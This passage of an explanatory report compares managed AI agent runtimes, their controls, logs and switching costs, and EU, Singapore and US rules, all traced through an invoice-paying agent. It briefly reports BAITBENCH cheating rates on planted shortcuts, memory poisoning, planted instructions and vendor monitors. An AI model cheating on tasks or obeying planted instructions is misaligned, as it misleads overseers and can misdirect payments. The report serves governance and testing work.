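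| Paid a thief | Ask the bank to recall the payment | A loss, if the money has already moved on |
| Sent a supplier the wrong email | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first email |
| Exposed a password | Replace it | Anything someone did with it in the meantime |

Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, but it couldn't delete the copies of its four private repositories from the systems that had received them. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which is sensible when nobody yet knows everything an intruder has seen.

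The order of these repairs matters too. Suppose the agent changed Brandt's account number in the supplier register, paid the new account, and emailed Brandt to confirm. The company should correct the register first, because any other payment to Brandt would go to the wrong account. It should then call the bank, since the chance of recovering the money falls with time, and deal with the email last. Software engineers often undo the last action first, which here would mean starting with the email.

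The company shouldn't leave these repairs to the same agent until it knows what went wrong. If compaction removed an instruction, the agent may still be working from the faulty summary. Repairs can also happen twice, so a refund request or reversing entry needs a unique key, as a payment does.

Cancelling an action is easier than compensating for it. The payment tool could hold approved payments until five o'clock, and the mail system could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes. With the payment hold in place, if the manager had learned of the dispute on Wednesday afternoon, she could have cancelled the payment before the bank received it. The drawback is that suppliers would get their money a few hours later.

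## What do the cloud providers and model vendors offer, and who holds the controls?

The service that the company bought partly determines how the finance manager stops a payment and whose logs she reads afterwards. A company that wants an agent running on Claude can rent Anthropic's harness in three ways, which differ in who processes the suppliers' emails and who keeps the records.

### Three ways to rent a Claude agent

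The company can buy directly from Anthropic, which runs Claude Managed Agents on its own infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows*, Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a session is active, plus its normal price per token. Even if the invoice agent were active for all 72 hours from Monday to Wednesday, the runtime would add only $5.76.

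The company can also buy the service through its AWS account. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that employees then log in with AWS credentials and the cost appears on the AWS bill, but Anthropic still runs the models and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) notes that the data therefore leaves AWS's infrastructure. A company whose auditors have approved only AWS could easily assume from the product's name that the data stays there.

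The third way is Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which AWS previewed at the start of December. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's harness on a service that AWS operates. The agent's inputs and outputs stay inside AWS, and the customer pays only for the models and the AWS resources it uses, according to oaoage.

The two versions also differ in how narrowly a company can set permissions. On the version that Anthropic operates, every API function has a matching AWS permission, but Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS* lists the workspace as the only type of resource a permission can cover. If the payroll agent and the invoice agent share a workspace, the company may not be able to separate them with AWS permissions. On the Bedrock version, the company can set access for each agent and each session.

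On the version Anthropic operates, changes to stored credentials count as management events, which AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records by default. Most other agent actions count as data events (Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS 的 IAM 動作*), which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns this on. With the default settings, CloudTrail would show that somebody replaced the agent's bank credential, but not that anybody started the session that used it. An investigator would need Anthropic's session log for that.

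AWS now offers Claude models on machines inside the customer's building, for organisations that can't send their data to any outside data centre. The customer provides space and power, but AWS installs and operates the equipment. Amazon promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning its staff have no way to see the data on the chips, and says model providers can't see it either.

### Amazon's other runtimes

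AgentCore remains Amazon's general service for agents built with any model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds new features to help developers build agents faster* (2026) introduced AgentCore's managed harness, then in preview. The customer chooses a model, instructions and tools, and AWS then runs the harness. The customer can switch models later.

AWS has also previewed a payment service for agents, built with Coinbase and Stripe. It lets an agent pay for data, tools and the services of other agents, within spending limits (AWS). The payment to Brandt would still go through the company's own payment tool, so those limits wouldn't apply to it.

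Bedrock Managed Agents, the runtime AWS built with OpenAI, is still in public preview. AWS says it gives every agent its own AWS identity.

### OpenAI's Agents API, Frontier and dots

Customers of the Agents API who don't want to use OpenAI's sandbox can use their own machines or rent a sandbox from one of nine partners, including Cloudflare and Oracle. But for this service, OpenAI offers data residency (a commitment to keep data in a particular region) only in the United States (OpenAI). If the invoice company ran its sandbox in Frankfurt, the session that mentions Anna Keller's illness could still be stored in the United States, and the company would need a lawful basis under the GDPR for sending it there.

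In February, OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, a platform for managing agents, for "a limited set of customers" and promised wider access within months. It's meant to cover agents from OpenAI, the customer and other vendors, whether they run on local machines, in the customer's cloud or at OpenAI. TechInformed quotes OpenAI's claims that companies can limit access "to exactly what each task requires" and that actions are "visible and auditable". OpenAI's announcement names early users such as Uber and State Farm and gives figures for time saved, but none for how well the permissions or logs work. OpenAI told VentureBeat that Frontier doesn't replace its developer tools.

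Dots are always-on agents inside ChatGPT, each with its own computer in OpenAI's cloud. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that they can reach more than 4,000 apps. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it.

When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, but its connections are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything. This is a sensible limit, though the dot could still read and remember a planted instruction that influences a later task in which it has write access. Actions that affect a user's accounts must also pass an OpenAI check called auto-review, and OpenAI has a monitor that can pause or stop the agent.

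OpenAI launched dots on 29 September for its more expensive plans. By 2 December they were available worldwide on most paid plans and "enabled by default" on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An Enterprise administrator therefore has to turn them off if the company isn't ready for them.

The version closest to the invoice agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls a specialist dot, is still in preview. The employer gives it an identity and credentials for a single defined job. Invoice processing was one of the jobs OpenAI tested internally. Customers begin with a pilot in which OpenAI's engineers help define the agent's responsibilities.

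### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft separates hosting from management. Its Foundry Agent Service runs agents. For the service's hosted agents, which Microsoft introduced in preview in November 2025, the customer supplies the code in a container. Agent 365 is a register and control panel for agents, including those running outside Microsoft's cloud, and it builds on Entra's agent identities. Microsoft priced Agent 365 at $15 per user per month and set its general release for May 2026.

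Riley reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on letting Agent 365 manage specialist dots. If they succeed, the invoice company could see an agent that runs at OpenAI in the same list as its Microsoft agents, and disable that agent's Entra identity there. But if the agent logs in to the bank with a separate credential, disabling its Entra identity won't stop the payments. The administrator would also need a control that reaches OpenAI's harness or the bank.

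Google's main offer is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which absorbed its older Vertex AI service in April 2026. The platform runs agents written with Google's open-source Agent Development Kit or with other frameworks, and its Memory Bank keeps information between sessions. Google also offers ready-made agents that it runs entirely itself, such as Deep Research. Developers can start these agents through the Interactions API, which began as a beta in December 2025, and let them work in the background. Google stores the exchange by default. Developers can turn storage off, but agents can't work in the background without it.

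### Who holds which part

The table shows where each control normally sits. "Policy" means whatever enforces the limits on an agent, since the customer usually writes the limits.

| Offer | Harness | Memory | Identity | Policy | Logs | What the customer can move or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Customer or AWS | AWS or customer | AWS | AWS gateway | AWS | Its own harness; any model |
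| Bedrock Managed Agents with OpenAI (public preview) | AWS, with OpenAI's Codex | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | Codex's code is open source |
| Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock (preview) | AWS, with Anthropic's harness | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | Tools and code run in its AWS account |
| Claude Managed Agents from Anthropic (beta in May) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or AWS for logins | Anthropic | Anthropic, with API calls in CloudTrail if bought through AWS | Sandbox; copies of logs and notes |
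| Agents API (public beta) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI keys and stored customer credentials | OpenAI and the customer's tools | OpenAI | Sandbox; Codex's code is open source |
| Frontier (limited release in February) | Whoever runs each agent | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Promised: agents on its own machines or cloud |
| Dots (specialist dots in preview) | OpenAI | OpenAI | User's logins, or an account from the employer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Little; dots run on OpenAI's computers |
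| Foundry hosted agents | Customer, on Microsoft's machines | Microsoft or customer | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Agent code |
| Agent 365 | None | None | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Agents can run elsewhere |
| Google's Agent Platform | Customer, on Google's machines | Google or customer | Google | Google | Google | Agent code |
| Google's Interactions API (beta at launch) | Google, for ready-made agents | Google | Google keys | Google | Google | Conversation history |

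Customers of several of these services can host their own sandbox, and vendors advertise this prominently, but whoever runs the harness and stores the session has most of the control.

### Should the model's maker build the harness?

OpenAI bases its argument for doing both on how quickly models change. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) offered developers a "model-native harness" that is "built correctly for OpenAI models". With the Agents API, OpenAI also updates the harness whenever it releases a model, so customers don't have to. Anthropic's experience supports the argument, since one Claude model needed context resets and the next didn't.

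The published evidence for better results is thin. Jack Weissenberger, the chief technology officer of Ciridae, says in OpenAI's launch post that his company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it switched to the Agents API, and that the agents responded four times as fast. But he was comparing it with his company's old setup, in which running subagents was cumbersome. A fairer test would run the same OpenAI model in a good harness from another supplier. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in setups modelled on rivals' products than in one modelled on OpenAI's own, so pairing the model with its vendor's harness didn't help on at least one measure of safety.

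AWS starts from the customer's existing systems. In *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, Garman told Furrier (2026) in an interview, "We think about agents as the customers." Furrier describes a design in which models supply the intelligence while AWS supplies the data, identities, security controls and machines. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, Hinchcliffe (2026) interprets this as AWS wanting to "govern the work, not just supply the compute".

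This argument is strong if the invoice company keeps its ledger on AWS, because its existing permissions apply and the supplier records can stay where they are. It's weaker if the mailbox is with Microsoft and the payments go through a bank that doesn't recognise AWS identities. Many companies are in that position, with no single cloud already holding everything.

Okta, which sells identity software, argues that companies need an identity layer independent of any model provider, and that a provider shouldn't be the main security auditor of its own agents. Okta would profit if customers agreed, but the concern about auditing is reasonable and applies to cloud providers too. In the Bedrock version of Claude Managed Agents, AWS runs the harness, enforces the permissions and keeps the logs, so a company investigating a fault in AWS's service would depend on AWS's records.

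### Moving the invoice agent

Say the company uses Claude Managed Agents on Bedrock, with its payments going through an AgentCore gateway, and decides to move to OpenAI's Agents API. The ledger and the supplier register stay where they are. The rest of the work looks like this:

| Part | What the company can take | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text | Tests with the new model |
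| Payment tool | The program, if the company runs it | The connection and login |
| Notes about suppliers | The text | Read-only settings, source labels and expiry dates |
| Session history | A copy for auditors | Any unfinished task |
| Identity | A list of what the agent may do | Accounts and delegations in the ledger, mailbox and bank |
| Gateway rules | The written rules | Enforcement outside AgentCore |
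| Monitoring | Old logs | Alerts and searches that rely on AWS's formats |

Each payment run adds less than a megabyte of text, so even a year's worth would be easy to move. The controls around the text take much longer to move. Cedar is open source, so the company could run it elsewhere, but the rule that requires a supplier lookup within the past hour relies on AgentCore's record of earlier calls. Someone would have to supply that record on the new system or put the check in the payment tool.

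OpenAI's harness can't simply resume a session from Anthropic's log, because the two services record events differently and Anthropic's log doesn't contain everything its own harness was using. If the €14,200 payment is waiting for approval on the day of the move, the company has to settle it on the old service or start it again on the new one. The best time to switch is therefore the end of a payment run.

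Where the company put its safeguards affects whether they still work after the move. A payment key built from the invoice details still prevents a second payment to Brandt, as long as the bank stores the key, but a key built from Anthropic's tool-call ID doesn't. If the €5,000 limit is inside the payment tool, it moves with the tool, but if it is at the gateway, the company has to rebuild and test it before the new agent may pay anyone.

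The company could let the new agent prepare payments for a month, without permission to send them, and compare its list with the old agent's. That would expose missing instructions and notes before they cost money, but the company would pay for both agents that month.

A customer may have to migrate even if it stays with the same supplier, as users of OpenAI's Assistants API did. According to an AWS file that Tessl reproduces, AWS has closed its older Bedrock Agents service to new customers and recommends that existing customers move to AgentCore's managed harness.

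Spending commitments can also keep a customer with one cloud provider. Large AWS customers often promise to spend a set amount over several years in return for a discount. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* advertises that spending on Claude counts towards these commitments. A company with $300,000 of its commitment left to spend has a good reason to buy its agents through AWS, even if it would prefer another service.

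### What open standards and open code carry over

The payment tool is easy to reconnect if it uses MCP, the common standard for linking agents to tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. An MCP server gives the agent a description of each tool it offers, including what the tool does and what inputs it accepts. Any harness that supports MCP, including the Agents API and Claude Managed Agents, can use that description to call the tool.

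MCP conveys that `pay_supplier` takes an amount in cents, but not the agent's payment history, the finance manager's delegation to the agent, or the company's rule that payments above €5,000 need her approval. It has a standard way to use OAuth, but the new service still needs its own permission to log in.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and later also gave to the Linux Foundation, standardises how agents give each other work. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and where to reach it. Another agent can send it a task, follow the task's status and answer the first agent's questions. Neither has to reveal its memory, tools or instructions. If the company's assistant sends invoices to the invoice agent through A2A, the company could replace the invoice agent without changing the assistant. But because A2A keeps an agent's internals private, it provides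 no way to move the agent's notes, rules and sessions.

A company can take more with it when it leaves if the harness is open source. It could run the loop on its own servers using Codex's public code, which would let it change how prompts are built. It would then have to supply what OpenAI's hosted service adds, such as session storage, crash recovery and scheduled runs. If it also switched to another vendor's model, it would lose whatever advantage comes from using a harness made for OpenAI's models. OpenAI makes a technical argument for that pairing, but any such advantage would also make it harder for customers to leave.

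By "built on open standards", OpenAI mainly means that customers can connect their existing data, applications and agents to Frontier. This makes Frontier easier to adopt, but the description gives little information about how a company would move the memories and permissions its agents build up there to another product.

### A few companies in charge of many agents

Concentration has an advantage for safety. If OpenAI changes auto-review to make every dot ask before paying a new account, the change can reach millions of users at once. A small company couldn't build a monitor as good as a large vendor's. A regulator could also inspect a handful of runtimes far more easily than thousands of home-made ones.

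However, people who intend harm can avoid these runtimes by running an open-source harness with a model whose weights anyone can download, a setup Hugging Face used for its investigation. Rules in commercial runtimes are likely to be most effective against accidents and careless use, and will do less against a capable attacker. A mistake in one of these rules can also interrupt legitimate work for every customer.

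The companies that would enforce these rules also earn more when agents do more. OpenAI charges no separate fee for the Agents API and AWS charges none for Claude Managed Agents on Bedrock, so they make their money from the models, tools and machines that agents use. Matt Wood of AWS told Haranas that companies could have one agent per employee, per customer or per transaction. An approval step that makes an agent wait until morning reduces that use. Vendors still have reason to want safe agents, since a serious theft would drive customers away, but their defaults may be less strict than a customer's own risk requires.

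They may also favour their own products without blocking anyone else's. Anthropic promises that new features will reach Claude Platform on AWS, which it operates, on the same day as its own API. That gives customers who want the newest features a reason to let Anthropic process their data. A delay on Bedrock could be due to the time needed to integrate with another company's systems rather than Anthropic holding features back, but it would affect the customer's choice in the same way.

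The companies are less independent of each other than the number of brands suggests. *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft are both major investors in OpenAI, and that Anthropic is spending more than $110 billion on AWS. If the invoice company replaced OpenAI's managed agent on Bedrock with Anthropic's, the model and the harness would change, but AWS would still issue the agent's identity, enforce its permissions and keep its logs.

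Vendors also learn how their customers work. OpenAI sends engineers to help companies deploy agents on Frontier, and says it learns from this how its models need to improve (OpenAI). For specialist dots, OpenAI may supply the model, run the harness, monitor the agent and help write its job description. A customer that lets OpenAI do all four should at least have someone else test whether the agent stays within that description.

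### Rules on switching and market power

Competition authorities were concerned about cloud computing before these runtimes arrived. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that partnerships between large clouds and AI developers could make it harder to switch and could give the clouds access to sensitive information. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services wasn't working well and recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should face special rules. That November, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which would put extra duties on them.

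The EU's Data Act is more directly useful to the invoice company. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. After the transfer, the customer must have at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing.

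Free data transfer would save this company almost nothing. At about $0.09 per gigabyte, a common list price, moving 10 gigabytes of invoices and logs out of a cloud costs 90 cents. The expensive work is rebuilding the identities, rules and tests, and the ban on switching charges doesn't make the old provider pay for that. If the company runs the two agents side by side for a month, the old provider may still charge for data transfers at cost.

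The Act's strongest duty applies to providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented machines. They must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" on the new service, meaning roughly the same results from the same inputs. Providers of more complete services must offer open interfaces and let customers export data in a machine-readable form. A managed agent looks more like a complete service, so the company could ask for its notes and session records but probably couldn't require Anthropic or AWS to make the agent work at OpenAI. Providers can also withhold trade secrets, which might include the model's hidden reasoning or parts of the harness.

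Article 31 exempts from the switching rules any non-production version that a provider offers for testing and evaluation for a limited time. AWS and its partners could argue that the exemption covers both managed-agent previews on Bedrock. A customer that already uses one of them to pay real suppliers would have a good counterargument, but it would be safer to get a right to export its data written into the contract first.

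## Do rules and tests written for models fit a system that changes after release?

The agent that pays Brandt in December differs from the one the company tested in January because it now has a year of notes, access to the supplier register and a newer harness. The model's developer ran its tests before any of these changes, using its own prompts and tools. Those tests help the company only to the extent that the model behaves the same way in the company's setup.

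### How much the harness changes a test result

Researchers measure the effect of a harness, or scaffold, by changing it while keeping the model fixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this on questions that an assistant needs tools to answer. On the harder questions, changing the harness moved the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus by up to 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness.

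*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar results. Changing the harness alone shifted scores by up to 11 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs. In one case, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so most of these comparisons can't show which part of the harness caused the change.

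*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to contradict this, but the small share of variance it reports can reflect a real difference in success rates. Across 642 coding tasks, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. If two harnesses succeed on 57.5% and 42.5% of tasks, that 15-point gap explains only 0.075²/0.25, or about 2%, of the variance. By the same arithmetic, 0.3% corresponds to a gap of about five points. Accuracy barely changed between harnesses for two of the models tested, but a third, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one harness than with the other two. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another.

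The effect may be smaller for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists bug-repair scores from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and a narrower range, 73.2% to 77.6%, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This evidence is weak because different teams reported the scores and the second range combines two models. Starace's controlled comparison suggests the opposite.

An unchanged average can also hide a change that matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score. The invoice agent could get better at reading scanned PDFs and worse at spotting credit notes, with no change in its score. The paper also measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. The estimates ran from 0.15 on a test of web browsing to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, although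 the lower estimate is very uncertain, with a range from almost zero to 0.58.

Some safety traits may depend more on the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents cheat when a task contains a planted shortcut. When the researchers moved two models from their own harnesses to a shared one, GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. Dash and colleagues' comparison of two agents showed that memory poisoning depends much more on the software around the model. The invoice company may therefore learn something useful from a developer's test for cheating, but it learns little from a test for memory poisoning unless the test uses the company's own memory system.

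### What to test again, and when

The company could use this schedule:

| Change | What to retest | When |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All tasks and attacks, with the real tools and a copy of the memory | Before the switch |
| Harness update | Long tasks in which an early instruction has to survive compaction | Before it takes effect if the company can delay it, otherwise the same day |
| New tool or permission | Tasks that use it, and ways to combine it with existing tools | Before turning it on |
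| Growing memory | The same set of invoices, once with a copy of the memory and once without | Before each monthly payment run |
| New kind of document | Examples of that kind | Before the agent handles them without approval |

All of these tests need a copy of the payment tool that can't reach the bank.

A handful of test invoices won't be enough to show that the agent pays the right accounts. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing one harness setting moved GPT-4o's results on 15 customer service tasks by as much as four tasks, though chance alone could move a result by two. The company needs about 300 correct test payments in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent that pays the wrong account 1% of the time would still get through 300 payments without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

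Vendors can't test every configuration of an agent before release. Ten tools that a customer can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, and vendors can't test how the agent will behave with notes it hasn't written yet. But they can test each harness update on common tasks and tell customers what changed.

### Who is the provider of the invoice agent?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's 2024 AI Act in July 2026. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The terms are easy to confuse. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes both definitions but then describes deployers as those who design, train and sell AI.

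The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the definition of AI systems might miss agents' autonomous actions. The invoice company still seems unlikely to escape the Act, because that definition includes systems whose decisions influence a physical or virtual environment.

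If the company combines OpenAI's model with a software firm's harness on AWS's machines, the roles probably look like this:

| Party | Likely role | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Provider of the model | It also provides the system if it sells a finished agent, such as a dot |
| Software firm | Supplier of a component | It becomes the system's provider if it sells a working agent under its own name |
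| AWS | Supplier of services | It becomes the system's provider if it sells a managed agent under its own name |
| Invoice company | Deployer, and also provider if it assembled the agent for its own use | It is only the deployer if it bought a finished agent |

*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the line between provider and deployer collapses once a deployer puts a model in a loop and connects it to a live database. The roles remain distinct even when one company holds both. The practical difficulty is that a company can become the provider of an agent without controlling the parts it rents. It would then be responsible for a system that OpenAI and AWS can change.

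The Act deals with this partly through contracts. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model, tools and services must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### A costly agent can be low-risk in law

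*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, some of those products themselves, and systems whose purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so an agent that does this can fall outside the high-risk category even if it could lose €20,000 a day. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company's financial loss usually doesn't threaten.

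Some duties still apply. The company has to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the agent. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are communicating with one, unless it is obvious. Anna Keller should therefore be able to tell that an agent is answering her emails.

The agent's memory could bring the company under the high-risk rules. Over a year, the agent may have noted which purchasing clerks submit orders late or enter the wrong amounts. If the company then has the agent use those notes to help decide who gets promoted, the agent is being used to evaluate employees, which is on the list of high-risk uses. The company would become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the agent's purpose, even if the model, harness and tools stayed the same. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building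 AI Agents* advises companies to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. They should also review it when the agent starts keeping notes about people.

The law is less clear if nobody makes that decision. The finance manager might ask the agent to reduce late payments, and the agent might start sending managers a list of the clerks who cause them. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) writes that Article 25 doesn't suit agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the EU's AI Office to say who is responsible in such cases. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple.

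Vendors have good reason to ban high-risk uses in their contracts. Under draft EU guidance described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, agent platforms would fall under the high-risk rules unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude such uses. A vendor that clearly excludes them also avoids the duty to help a customer who ignores the ban. Schnurr notes that the Act leaves unclear whether the vendor would still owe some help as the supplier of a component.

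### When does a change count as a new system?

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the idea to EU product law, which has similar rules for machinery. Unlike a machine, which usually changes when someone replaces a part, an agent can change every time it saves a note.

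*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that adaptation the provider anticipated isn't a substantial modification, but that unforeseen learning after release could be. The paper recommends treating an agent's stored state as part of its design and recording each version. Without those records, nobody can compare the current agent with the one that passed the assessment.

For the agent that helps decide promotions, the rule might work like this:

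| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The agent notes another late order | Probably not, if the assessment covered such notes |
| The company lets it read staff emails | Probably, if the assessment didn't cover this |
| The vendor changes how it summarises notes | Possibly, if summaries now leave out facts in an employee's favour |
| The vendor replaces the model | Unclear, unless the provider planned and tested for replacements |
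| The company also uses it for dismissals | Unclear, because the purpose grows within the same listed area |

Schnurr points out that providers can make later changes less likely to count by defining the first assessment broadly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer might steer a model with prompts instead of further training, and then argue that the system hasn't really changed, even when the effect is the same. Deployers could also do this with a memory store, since a note such as "treat late orders as a sign of carelessness" could affect every later appraisal.

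Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. This would suit memory well, since memory can drift gradually. The checks would add to providers' costs, as Schnurr acknowledges, but a provider that kept old versions of the memory could test January's against December's.

That check could still miss changes that start in another system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's system for scoring patients' risk gets a planned update, and a second system that uses those scores becomes worse at spotting deteriorating patients, even though nobody has modified that second system. A company with several agents could have the same problem if an update to the agent that records late orders changes what the promotion agent reads.

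### Logs, human oversight and the new dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments didn't rewrite the articles on logging and human oversight.

Those articles require a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. If the promotion agent's only record were AgentCore's raw events, a 30-day expiry would be too short. Deleting a finished session on Managed Agents after a month could also break the six-month rule. The Act doesn't expressly require the log to contain each prompt,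 so a company might comply and still be unable to tell whether compaction had removed a fact that would have helped an employee.

People must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must assign this job to people with the necessary training and authority. A button that pauses only the main agent probably wouldn't be enough if its subagents kept sending appraisals to managers.

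High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hosted agent could lose this exemption quickly, because its vendor may redesign the harness at any time. The amendments don't specify how a company would find out about such a change.

The choice of vendor can also determine the regulator. The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same provider, while national authorities supervise most others. If Anthropic sells the managed agent, the AI Office would normally supervise Anthropic. If AWS counts as the provider of the Bedrock version, a national authority would supervise AWS, even though the model is the same. A company that only uses the agent stays under national supervision either way.

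### Singapore, NIST and access before release

Singapore's guidance is for organisations that deploy agents. Its government launched a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it on 20 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four aims:

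- assess and limit risks before deployment
- make people meaningfully accountable
- use technical controls and processes
- help end users act responsibly

Singapore's framework would be more useful to the invoice company than the EU's list of high-risk purposes, because it applies to an agent that only pays suppliers. It also covers agents bought from someone else. It is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

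In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST started an initiative on agents alongside its work on identity. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The standards wouldn't be binding in themselves, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) suggests they could influence what buyers and financial supervisors require.

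The US government's access before release is limited to the model itself. Lawfare's October 2026 article on this access describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Examiners could find out whether a model can help someone break into a bank. They couldn't examine the invoice agent, because its notes, tools and permissions don't exist until a customer sets it up.

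Government action on a model can still affect every agent that uses it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A company running an agent on either model would have had to pause the agent or switch it to a model the company might not have tested.

### Could cloud providers act as intermediaries?

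Regulators can't inspect every company's agent, but much of the agents' activity passes through a few large clouds. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against customers who break the rules.

The proposal was mainly about training powerful models, which is easy to notice because it uses so much computing power. An earlier US order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so with 100 billion active parameters, the 6 million tokens in the invoice agent's three-day task would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Reaching the threshold would take more than 80 million such tasks. An agent that breaks into a bank could use no more computing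 power than one that pays suppliers, so a cloud provider couldn't identify it by how much it uses.

The other roles carry over better. Runtime providers already isolate sessions and keep logs, and they can disable an agent's identity or close its sandbox. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper on export controls by Heim and Egan, notes that cloud providers can restrict access by location, while an exporter has no direct control over where its chips go after the first sale. It also recommends checking customers' identities. For agents, such checks could help investigators find out who was behind an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

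Verification is the difficult part, because the provider would have to look at what the agent is doing. *Compute Monitoring* warns that governments could make cloud providers open and disclose confidential customer data that goes well beyond records of computing use. This objection is stronger for runtimes than for training, since a session log may contain suppliers' bank details and the note about Keller's illness. A narrower duty would require the provider to keep records of who controlled an agent and when it ran, suspend the agent after a confirmed attack, and release its logs only under a legal order. This would help more with investigating attacks than with preventing them. Its drafters would also have to specify who the intermediary is when OpenAI runs the harness and AWS runs the sandbox.

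### Should the rules apply to the model or the system?

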